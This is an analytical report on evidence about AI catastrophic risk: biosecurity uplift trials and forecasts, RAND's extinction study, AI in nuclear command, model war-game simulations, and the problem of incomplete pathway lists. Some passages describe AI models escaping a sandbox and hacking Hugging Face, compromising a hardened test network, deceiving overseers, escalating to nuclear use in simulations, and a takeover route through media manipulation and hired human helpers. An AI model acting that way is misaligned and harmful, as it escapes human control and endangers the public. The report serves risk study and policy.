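Only 57 people took part. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, did the written problems, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one coding task. Some participants had already worked on testing AI models, which few beginners have done. The measured effect is probably too large for these weaknesses to explain, but the exact multiple could easily differ for other people.

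### How both results can be true

The two studies measured success differently. Participants at a computer got credit for each question they answered well, even if they answered others badly. Those in the laboratory had to complete three long tasks, and one contaminated dish could undo a week of good decisions. If the other steps were hard enough, someone could be four times as good at answering questions but hardly more likely to finish the workflow.

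Many biologists would explain the gap by tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and watching and that is hard to put into words. Some evidence from the trial supports this. People in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands.

A later study complicates this explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, describe how researchers from SecureBio and RAND re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a part of the DNA task that needs no manual skill, in which participants choose the right pieces from a list and a suitable way to join them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested any materials had requested the right ones. But many of the 56 had also requested other pieces,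 and then used the wrong ones. On the new count, only 29 people had both the right pieces and a workable method, and 12 succeeded.

The success rate for the manual part of the task therefore rises from 21% (12 of 56) to as much as 41% (12 of 29). The true figure may be lower, because people who made good choices at the computer were probably also more capable at the bench. Even so, many participants had failed before their manual skill could affect the result.

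The AI had often misled them. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Beginners often cannot spot mistakes that an expert might notice. A wrong answer could waste days of laboratory work, whereas in the study by Zhang and colleagues it meant losing a mark. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. By the end of the eight weeks, the AI group had lost some confidence in the models, while the internet group had grown more convinced that AI would have helped.

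What to expect from the next trial depends heavily on why beginners fail. If they lack manual skill, a better chatbot may help them little. If the chatbot gives them bad advice, developers will fix part of the problem as they improve their products. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. The researchers expect that a new trial could show greater uplift.

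### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before anyone knew them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast for the core workflow was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%.

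The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, though they too expected AI to double the success rate. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain. Perhaps people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. If so, expert judgement is an unreliable source for the inputs that pathway models need most.

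The institute also asked forecasters for the chance that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. The answers also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's figures too, so some of them may simply have moved toward the group's view.

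Most of these forecasters had badly overestimated how well the AI group would do, yet the median risk estimate fell by only a third. That is reasonable, because the trial measured only one input to the risk, the laboratory skill of beginners. It did not measure how many people want to start an epidemic, and accidents at professional laboratories do not depend on beginners' skill.

The forecasters treated hypothetical results in much the same way. When the institute asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median risk estimate was 0.7%. A fivefold higher success rate thus roughly doubled their estimate of the risk. If half of the participants succeeded, they put it at 1.3%. Even a dramatic result from a single experiment would therefore leave most of the original disagreement about AI and biological weapons in place.

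The forecasters did not expect a dramatic result soon. Their median forecasts for the AI group were 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. These may prove too low, because AI models have improved on written tests faster than most forecasters expected, as Parry and colleagues note, and because the forecasters answered before Rodriguez and colleagues had shown how much of the failure came from mistakes that newer models avoid.

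### Beginners, single steps and missing safeguards

People with a little training may gain more from AI than beginners, although beginners have the most to learn. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, an expert review from September 2026, suggests that people with basic university training in biology can ask more precise questions and check the answers. The trial offers no support for this, since prior experience made no clear difference to AI's effect on participants' success in growing cells. But all the participants were close to beginners, so the trial could hardly have detected a difference between beginners and biologists.

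There are far more beginners, but a trained person who lacks one skill is much closer to success. Models will probably be able to fill that gap before they can guide a beginner through the whole process. If so, governments that wait for a trial to show a large effect on beginners will learn of the danger late. In his essay for METR, Righetti calls on researchers to start piloting trials with expert teams now. He expects these trials to be harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

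The trial covered only the middle of the pathway. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they did the tasks separately, and they stopped well short of anything that could hurt someone. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the missing steps as the main reason for calm. If an attack has seven steps and each has a 50% chance of success, fewer than one attempt in a hundred will work, and help with a few steps will not raise that rate much.

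But small gains at every step multiply. If AI made each of the seven steps in the invented example 1.42 times as likely to succeed, which is the pooled estimate from the trial, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to about 9%. The trial itself showed no sign of such compounding. In the same analysis, the estimated effect on all three core tasks together was 1.32, slightly less than the effect on a typical single task. This may be because the same capable people tend to succeed at everything, with or without AI.

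*Safeguards on and off.* Active Site's participants used models without safety filters, so the trial measured how much the models could help a beginner, not how much help the public products would give. Yet Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards in place, and 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes a report from Anthropic in September 2026 that people had got round its biological safeguards. They were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant harm. Results without filters also apply directly to open-weight models, because anyone can download their trained parameters and remove the safeguards.

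### How expert reviews read the evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in the same month as the trial, finds that AI systems now match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It also finds substantial uncertainty about the effect on actual risk, because the weapons are physically hard to produce and uplift studies are hard to carry out. Several developers added safeguards to models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners develop such weapons.

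More recent reviews have not settled the question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the Active Site trial with the study by Zhang and colleagues and concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, have outperformed the median expert at designing DNA and automating laboratory work. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), published in July, is more alarming. It says that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. The two reviews conflict less than their difference in tone suggests, because the Atlantic Council describes what a model can offer, while the Active Site trial measured what beginners managed to do with it.

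None of the experiments so far covers specialised biological tools, which design proteins or predict the effect of a genetic change. The US National Academies examined these tools in a March 2025 report, which *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025) summarises as a plan for gaining the benefits while limiting misuse. The committee set out to isolate the risk that AI adds to what biologists could already do, and the National Academies call this added risk ∆AI. It is the same concept as uplift, but the likely user is a trained biologist, so a trial of undergraduates using chatbots provides almost no evidence about it.

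*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists uplift studies as a priority and recommends pairing them with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. A threshold would have helped readers interpret the study by Hong and colleagues, which found that AI probably did not make beginners more than 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Nobody had agreed in advance whether an increase of that size would be tolerable, so people can keep the view they already held by citing either the top of the interval as cause for worry or the middle as reassurance.

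### Results that arrive after the models have changed

The trial began in June 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Developers launched four new frontier models while the participants were still in the laboratory. Righetti writes that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four full-time for more than a year. By contrast, he says, a company typically has a few days to a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. He considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since a leading written test of biological ability can cost just as much to create.

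Cyberattacks show how much can change in that time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published that December, the institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network, which was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. Still, AI models went from first beating the small network to consistently beating the hardest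 one in about eight months, roughly as long as Hong and colleagues took to get from their first laboratory session to publication.

Progress will probably be slower in biology than in hacking. An AI agent can attempt a break-in, fail and try again within minutes, but cells take days to grow, and someone has to look after them. The parts of the pathway done on a computer don't have this delay. They include the kind of advice that misled so many of Active Site's participants, and Rodriguez and colleagues found improvement there within about a year.

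Newer models still have weaknesses that would matter in a laboratory. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five of them the records from 20 real research projects in drug discovery and genomics, and asked each to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which Reilly and colleagues based on the original scientists' decisions. The score may be a little harsh, because a different choice might sometimes have been just as good. The models were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose the next one. A trained biologist might be able to supply such hints where a beginner could not, which is one more reason to run trials with trained people.

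Righetti proposes a large trial about every six months, with several models in each. Companies would still use quick written tests for every release, and the trials would show how far those tests can be trusted. He accepts that this works only when a company can reverse its decision. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than the written tests suggested, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards, and the extra risk will have lasted a few months. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so for those models the evidence would have to come before release.

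## What has it shown about nuclear weapons and human extinction?

Nobody can run a trial of nuclear war or human extinction the way researchers can watch beginners make a harmless virus, so analysts have to reason from physical limits, past false alarms and simulated crises. Three RAND researchers (a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician) examined human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025.

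### The RAND study

The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. One convincing scenario would prove it wrong. Michael Vermeer, the scientist on the team, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, and Vermeer notes that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

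They chose nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly see these as threats to human existence.

They concluded that nuclear weapons would not cause human extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, they expect that some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, in which soot from fires blocks sunlight. People live in too many places for anyone to target them all. Fires in the most fuel-dense areas would produce less ash than the meteor impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland.

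Pathogens were harder to assess. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and one that killed 99.9999% would still leave about 8,300. The team thought that engineered pathogens could probably be almost 100% lethal and that an AI could help to spread them. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. According to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

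Ordinary climate change did not qualify as an extinction threat, because people could move as far as the poles, but deliberate heating with gases far more potent than carbon dioxide did. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic that people produce each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit to live. The RAND report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it adds that AI's part in such a scheme is unclear. Anyone attempting it would have to produce the gases on an industrial scale and hide the work from international monitors.

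The team therefore dismissed one route, left one open and found a third that might refute the team's hypothesis. Vermeer's overall conclusion, that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, depends on how difficult the last two routes would be to carry out. He stresses that none of the three could happen by accident.

Vermeer writes that an AI would fail to cause human extinction unless it had that goal, controlled the physical systems that do the damage, could win people's help while hiding what it was doing, and could keep running without them. The last condition matters because power stations and data centres would soon stop if the people who maintain them died. But he also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

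Since all four capabilities are necessary, each can serve as a warning sign. Outsiders could look for robots that maintain a power grid without human help, or for companies that give AI control of chemical plants. Deception is harder to monitor, and developers have already observed AI that is capable of it, as Scientific American notes. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) describes a related incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two of its models escaped from a "sandbox", a closed test environment, and hacked into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. An AI that could hide its actions might also hide its progress towards the other three capabilities, so a lack of warnings will become less reassuring as AI improves.

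Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting globe-heating chemicals, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. The first three would also protect people against human attackers and natural disease, so they are worth doing even if no AI ever acquires the four capabilities.

### How the outcome changes the verdict

Vermeer expects an all-out nuclear war to be "cataclysmic" but to fall short of extinction. Other researchers use the much lower threshold of global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* cites one definition, a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion. The Global Challenges Foundation sets the threshold at the deaths of 10% of the world's population. RAND (2024) also used this broader category when it reviewed AI, nuclear war and four other threats for the US Department of Homeland Security.

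An all-out nuclear war would almost certainly kill more than 10 million people and could well kill more than 10% of the population. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would kill more than eight billion, but the RAND team would still have to record that extinction had not occurred. Someone who reads that AI could not cause extinction through nuclear weapons might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the nuclear danger from AI is small. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, makes a similar complaint in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It points out that the RAND team regarded two of its three routes to nuclear use as serious risks, and called them non-existential only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors.

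If a catastrophe killed 99.99% of people, the 800,000 survivors could have billions of descendants. The difference between that and extinction therefore matters a great deal to people who give weight to future generations, but it should hardly affect how carefully a government guards its missiles.

The conclusion also depends on how long a period after the catastrophe the analysis covers. In a passage quoted by The Sociable, the RAND team accepts that a small population in a collapsed society would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, and that the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to rebuild.

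The team also accepts that a capable attacker might use several methods together. For example, a disease would not need to be as lethal if nuclear strikes on the survivors followed it. Nuclear weapons could then contribute to extinction even though they could not cause it alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* argues more broadly that AI risk arises from interactions between fields such as biology, cyber operations and nuclear stability. Such interactions are a problem for anyone who analyses one pathway at a time, because the number of possible combinations of two or more routes rises from four with three routes to more than a thousand with ten.

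### Three ways AI could lead to a nuclear launch

Even one nuclear launch may be enough to cause mass casualties. The RAND report describes three ways AI might lead to a launch. An AI could gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems, it could deceive the people who can order a launch, or a government could deliberately make AI part of the process of deciding on one.

A common reply is that launch systems are hardened against attack and isolated from the internet. This is a good answer to the danger of unauthorised control, because software cannot send an order to a machine it cannot reach. Recent events have weakened the case for hardening more than the case for isolation, because the models that broke out of OpenAI's sandbox and those that defeated the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network had some connection to exploit. To reach a system with no outside connection, an attacker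 would probably need an insider or a flaw planted in a component before installation.

Engineers also have to maintain the isolation. The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command, control and communications network, the equipment that carries warnings to leaders and orders to the forces. In Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, describes this work and the integration of AI as parts of a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernisation. Each new component brings software and suppliers that someone has to check. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, also mention the use of AI in the network's cybersecurity. This may well make a break-in less likely, but it also puts AI inside the network that the isolation is meant to protect.

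Isolation protects much less against deception, because a president's advisers and news sources are not isolated. The RAND team distinguishes "soft" disinformation, such as messages that persuade leaders an adversary is about to strike, from "hard" disinformation, which is manipulated technical data or signals. A barrier around the network might keep out some forged data, but it cannot stop a genuine sensor from producing misleading readings. During the Cold War, warning staff once mistook a flock of geese for Soviet bombers, and in 1979 a training tape caused a false alarm without any outside attacker.

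If a government puts AI into the decision chain, the danger is that the system will be wrong or that people will trust it too much. Preventing break-ins would not remove this danger, because the government authorized the system.

### Where AI stands in nuclear command

According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), all of the nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. China joined the United States in saying so in November 2024. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials discuss why this agreement is only a starting point.

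These pledges cover only the final decision. Before a leader makes it, a person or a machine has to detect a possible attack, judge whether it is real and list possible responses. A president who had a few minutes to choose from an AI's list, based on an AI's warning, would still be keeping the pledge.

American early-warning systems already use partly automated technology to detect and track missiles (Agahi, 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*). AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. Better data checks might catch another error like the stray training tape. But if one AI system combined satellite and ground radar readings, a single fault in it could corrupt both, a common cause of failure like the relay defect at the West German reactor.

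Scharre and Depp say that nuclear operations are, for now, "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that such uses can be dangerous too. It describes "left of launch" operations, in which a military uses AI to predict an enemy launch and tries to disable the missiles before they leave the ground. AI takes no part in deciding to fire a nuclear weapon in these operations, but a country that expects to lose its missiles this way has a reason to fire them early, much as Lin fears with vulnerable silos. A promise of human control would not remove that reason.

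The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Pathway analysis is well suited to finding such safeguards. One possible rule would require confirmation from two sensors that share no AI software, and another would require the system to show officers the evidence both for and against an attack. Other governments would find it difficult to verify compliance with either rule.

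### Models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one and notified only that player.

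| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The samples are small because each model played only 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars came from simulated accidents, after it had chosen a less extreme nuclear option. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

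No model made a concession in 329 turns, although eight of the available actions were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender. Threats rarely worked. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when it faced a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. The possible effect of deadlines is still worrying, because a missile warning leaves only minutes to respond. A model that avoided escalation in tests without time pressure might still escalate in a real emergency.

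Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use. They wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models to choose one of five responses, ranging from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common, making up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

Part of the gap comes from how the two studies count nuclear use. Payne counts a game if a model used a nuclear weapon on any turn, and the games lasted about 16 turns on average. If turns were independent, a model with a 2% chance of using one on each turn would do so in about 28% of 16-turn games, which is still far below 64%. The set-up probably explains much of the rest, since Payne's models could win or lose the game and faced an opponent who kept escalating, while the other models answered a single question.

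The models' answers to the same question also varied. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, with the options in a random order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use at least once and a non-nuclear option at least once. An official who asked only once would not see this variation.

On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some threaten early use to deter a conventional attack. The study did not include human experts for comparison, but it cites an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

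*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which only one of two fictional countries has nuclear weapons, the other cannot retaliate, and a launch always wins. The rules make launching the correct move, so a model's choice to launch is little evidence of how it would act in a crisis where the enemy can fire back. The paper is more informative about how wording and language affect a model's answer. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Some also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, although the best move was the same.

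These experiments cover one step of the pathway, the advice a model gives when asked. An analyst would still have to estimate how often leaders would ask for advice and how often they would follow it. The results apply only to the versions tested, and developers have since released stronger models. The tests do give a government good reason to distrust a model that has answered a question only once, in one language and without a deadline.

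### Taking control without killing everyone

The RAND team asked how an AI could kill every human directly. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. The same proportion of the world's population today would be about a million people. By contrast, the RAND team found that even the deaths of 99.99% of people might not lead to extinction. Once an AI had taken control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

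This objection relaxes two of RAND's four requirements. An AI that ruled over people could order them to keep the power stations running, so it would not need to survive without people until much later. It also would not need to start with the goal of extinction, because control is useful for many other goals. An AI could therefore take control while still well short of meeting RAND's requirements.

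The Rotterdam example is weaker than the ratio suggests. The bombing came four days into an invasion by an army that could occupy the country, and the Germans threatened to bomb other cities. An AI would need an equivalent force. Britain lost more than 40,000 civilians in the Blitz, a share of its population several times larger than the Dutch lost in Rotterdam, and fought on. People also tend to surrender because they expect to live. If they believed an AI meant to exterminate them, they would have much less reason to give up.

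One reader of the Observatory's essay replied that even a superhuman AI would have limited tools, and that the first step should be to name a strategy it could use. Many warnings about extinction don't name a strategy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds a "notable lack" of step-by-step accounts of how AI could go from having its current abilities to becoming a catastrophic threat. The Observatory does suggest some means, such as manipulating the media, robbing banks electronically and hiring people to do the physical work. It told the reader that, once in power, an AI could order one part of the population to kill another, as human rulers have done in genocides.

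The Observatory's answer is convincing about what could happen after a takeover, because history shows that a ruler with enough control can kill a population without advanced technology. It is weaker on the takeover itself, because a list of useful crimes does not explain how an AI would defeat the armies, police forces and rival AI systems that would resist it. But the RAND team did not examine this route, so its findings cannot rule it out. The objection therefore limits the RAND conclusion to three kinds of direct killing and leaves open whether a takeover is feasible.

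Analysts could study that question in stages too. Scribner lists abilities that AI would first have to improve greatly, including long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Developers can test for each of these without knowing what an AI would do after it had won. Routes that nobody has thought of are a separate problem.

### From the findings to a policy

In Scientific American, Vermeer argues against shutting down AI development as a precaution against possible human extinction. He thinks a shutdown would make sense only if people did not care much about the benefits of AI, but that they do care about them.

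The study gives this conclusion some support. If extinction requires a deliberate plan, control of heavy industry and long concealment, people will probably have time to notice and respond, so carrying on is less dangerous. But noticing in time depends on warning indicators that a deceptive AI could defeat. The Observatory calls such a "wait and see" approach irresponsible, even if the danger falls short of extinction.

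The rest of the argument comes from a judgement about AI's benefits, which the study did not measure. It also did not estimate a probability of extinction to weigh against them, because the team doubted that such forecasts were useful for policy. Vermeer's "only" is also too strong, because two people could value the benefits equally and still disagree about a shutdown if one put the chance of extinction at one in a million and the other at one in ten. A temporary pause would also delay the benefits rather than end them, as extinction would.

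An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* makes the opposite judgement, because no other effort at resilience matters if humanity dies out. The expert also thinks extinction could be more likely than not unless people change course. The expert and Vermeer therefore disagree partly about values and partly about probability, and more research on warheads or pathogens would settle only a little of their disagreement.

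A government considering an AI shutdown would also have to consider the catastrophes that RAND's definition excludes, such as a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people. Those catastrophes would strengthen the case for action against AI, though not necessarily for a shutdown. Lin argues that the material risk of nuclear war lies with the weapons, which a shutdown of AI would leave in place. A government could reduce AI's part in that risk by keeping it out of the most sensitive parts of nuclear warning and command, without stopping its development elsewhere.

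## What does a list of pathways leave out?

The RAND team examined three direct ways of killing everyone, but not a takeover. Most pathway analyses have a gap of this kind, because an analyst can assess only the routes that somebody has thought of. She cannot tell from her list how much danger lies outside it, which is known as the completeness problem. Nuclear engineers argued about this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Their version was easier, because a reactor has a fixed design, whereas an AI system might change and search for new ways to cause harm.

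### What the reactor reviewers said

In July 1977 the NRC set up a group of seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) accepted that no event tree or fault tree can be mathematically complete. They argued that analysts should instead show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk. They counted an omission as significant if it would at least double the overall risk.

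The reviewers could not agree even by that standard. Since the study's publication, nobody had found a new accident sequence that would double its total. Reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years, perhaps long enough for a major omission from the list to have caused a near miss, and the only possible example was a fire at the Browns Ferry plant. Some members therefore thought that unlisted sequences could multiply the risk by a small factor at most. Some had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up", and one, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give high confidence in a figure well below the limit set by experience.

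The group was no more certain about the study's total. Rasmussen's team had handled common-cause failures poorly, which tended to make the estimate too low, but had also given no credit for operators improvising during an accident, which tended to make it too high. Lewis and colleagues could not tell which error was larger, but they were sure that the stated margin of error, a factor of five, was too small. In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, an interviewer asked Lewis whether this meant the findings might be right but nobody could measure whether they were. "That's exactly right," he said. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average figure was probably 12 times too high, but it also put the error bars at 13 times too small.

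In January 1979 the NRC said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. It kept the method and told its staff they could use the estimates to compare designs or requirements, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. Thirty years later, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (Drouin, Parry and colleagues, 2009) was still advising the agency on how to handle the uncertainties in such assessments.

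Ten weeks after the NRC's announcement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Kemeny (1979), who chaired the presidential commission on the accident, wrote in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened* that it began with "an extremely small and unimportant malfunction". A valve then stuck open, coolant leaked out, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling.

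This kind of accident was already on the list, since the 1975 study had named small coolant leaks, routine disturbances and human errors as important contributors to the risk. But regulators had given it too little attention. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect the study's finding. A government that commissions a list of AI pathways could make the same mistake.

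The accident also did not prove that the study's total was too low. The upper limit set by several hundred reactor-years of experience was less than 100 times the study's core-melt estimate. Even if the estimate was right, the chance of a meltdown that early was roughly 1% or more, and one accident is not enough to tell an underestimate from bad luck.

### Five known pathways and a sixth

Suppose an analyst has studied five pathways and gives each a 1% chance of causing a mass-casualty event in the next ten years. The numbers are invented. If the pathways are independent, the chance of at least one event is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Now suppose a sixth pathway, which nobody has listed, has a 5% chance. The true chance of at least one event is then 1 − (0.99⁵ × 0.95), or 9.7%.

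Her work on the five pathways gives her no information about the sixth. More research on them would make her 4.9% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the true risk of 9.7%. If governments blocked all five completely, her estimate would fall to zero, but the true risk would still be 5%.

The assumption of independence can mislead her too. Setting the sixth pathway aside, suppose the other five all depend on a single jump in AI capability, which has a 5% chance of happening. Each pathway has a 20% chance of causing an event if the jump happens and no chance otherwise. Each still has a 1% chance overall (20% of 5%), so five separate studies would produce the same five results as before.

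| Assumption | At least one event | Two or more events |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent pathways | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| The same five and an unlisted route at 5% | 9.7% | 0.3% |
| Five pathways with one common cause | 3.4% | 1.3% |

If the events share a cause, they tend to happen together, so the chance of at least one falls. The average number of events stays the same, but having two or more in a decade becomes about 13 times as likely. This matters if a country could cope with an epidemic or a failed power grid but not both.

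The 3.4% is also an average of two situations. The chance of at least one event is 67% if the jump has happened and zero if it hasn't. An analyst who knew this would spend less time refining her five estimates and more time looking for signs of the jump. If the jump also opened the sixth route, the same signs would warn of that route even though nobody had named it.

Real pathways probably lie between these extremes. Jackson and colleagues note that AI capabilities tend to improve together, which suggests a common cause, but a biological attack also depends on laboratories and a nuclear launch does not. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of link, in which one event leads to the next. Discovering a new weakness can start a run of attacks, and damage to power grids and transport can spread to financial markets.

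### Routes that nobody can name

The analyst might have found the sixth route with more imagination. Soares makes the stronger claim that an AI far more capable than people would find routes that no human could list. Toby Shevlane and others warned that it is difficult to anticipate every plausible pathway to extreme risk, especially when highly capable models could find creative strategies. Carpenter and colleagues quote this warning and would replace "difficult" with "impossible".

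A terrorist blocked by a safeguard may try one of the few other methods he knows. A much more capable agent would know more methods, including some its opponents had never considered, and would choose whichever worked best against the defences it found. Blocking the listed routes would then do more to change the agent's method than to prevent its success.

The weakest part of the argument that a capable AI could find routes missing from the list is the assumption that more workable routes exist. Greater ability helps an agent find a route only if there is one. A chess champion will beat a beginner from the normal starting position, but cannot win with only a king. Much therefore depends on the money, machines and access that an AI would start with, which people can investigate without predicting what it would do.

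Khlaaf's demand for falsifiable claims is the natural reply to Soares. Each time a sceptic shows that one route is closed, a believer can answer that the AI would use another. If no result could count against the claim, a government could not tell whether its safeguards had reduced the danger. The same argument could also be made about any powerful new technology, because nobody can rule out unknown routes. The possibility of such routes therefore cannot show that the danger from AI is large.

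But people can test some predictions without knowing the mechanism. They can check whether the champion beats the beginner by having the two play. Nobody can test a prediction of extinction that way, so any evidence has to come from smaller contests and from conditions that many routes to extinction share.

Researchers could, for example, measure how often AI surprises them. Before a test, engineers would list every way they think a model might get past a barrier, and afterwards they would count how many of its successes used a listed method. Soares's claim would look stronger if newer models increasingly succeeded by unlisted methods, and weaker if longer lists soon covered nearly every success. Models compromised the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network even though nobody had deliberately planted a way in, which is some evidence that AI can already find its own routes through software.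 It is much weaker evidence about laboratories or armies, where a failed attempt is a bigger setback and people are more likely to notice it.

An analyst could estimate how many ordinary pathways a list leaves out by borrowing a method from ecologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose two teams separately list 20 pathways each. If 16 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 16, or 25. The teams have found 24 of them and missed one. If only five appear on both lists, the estimated total is 80, and they have missed 45. The method assumes the teams think independently. Two teams that have read the same books will share blind spots and underestimate what they have missed. The method also can't count routes that only a superhuman agent could find.

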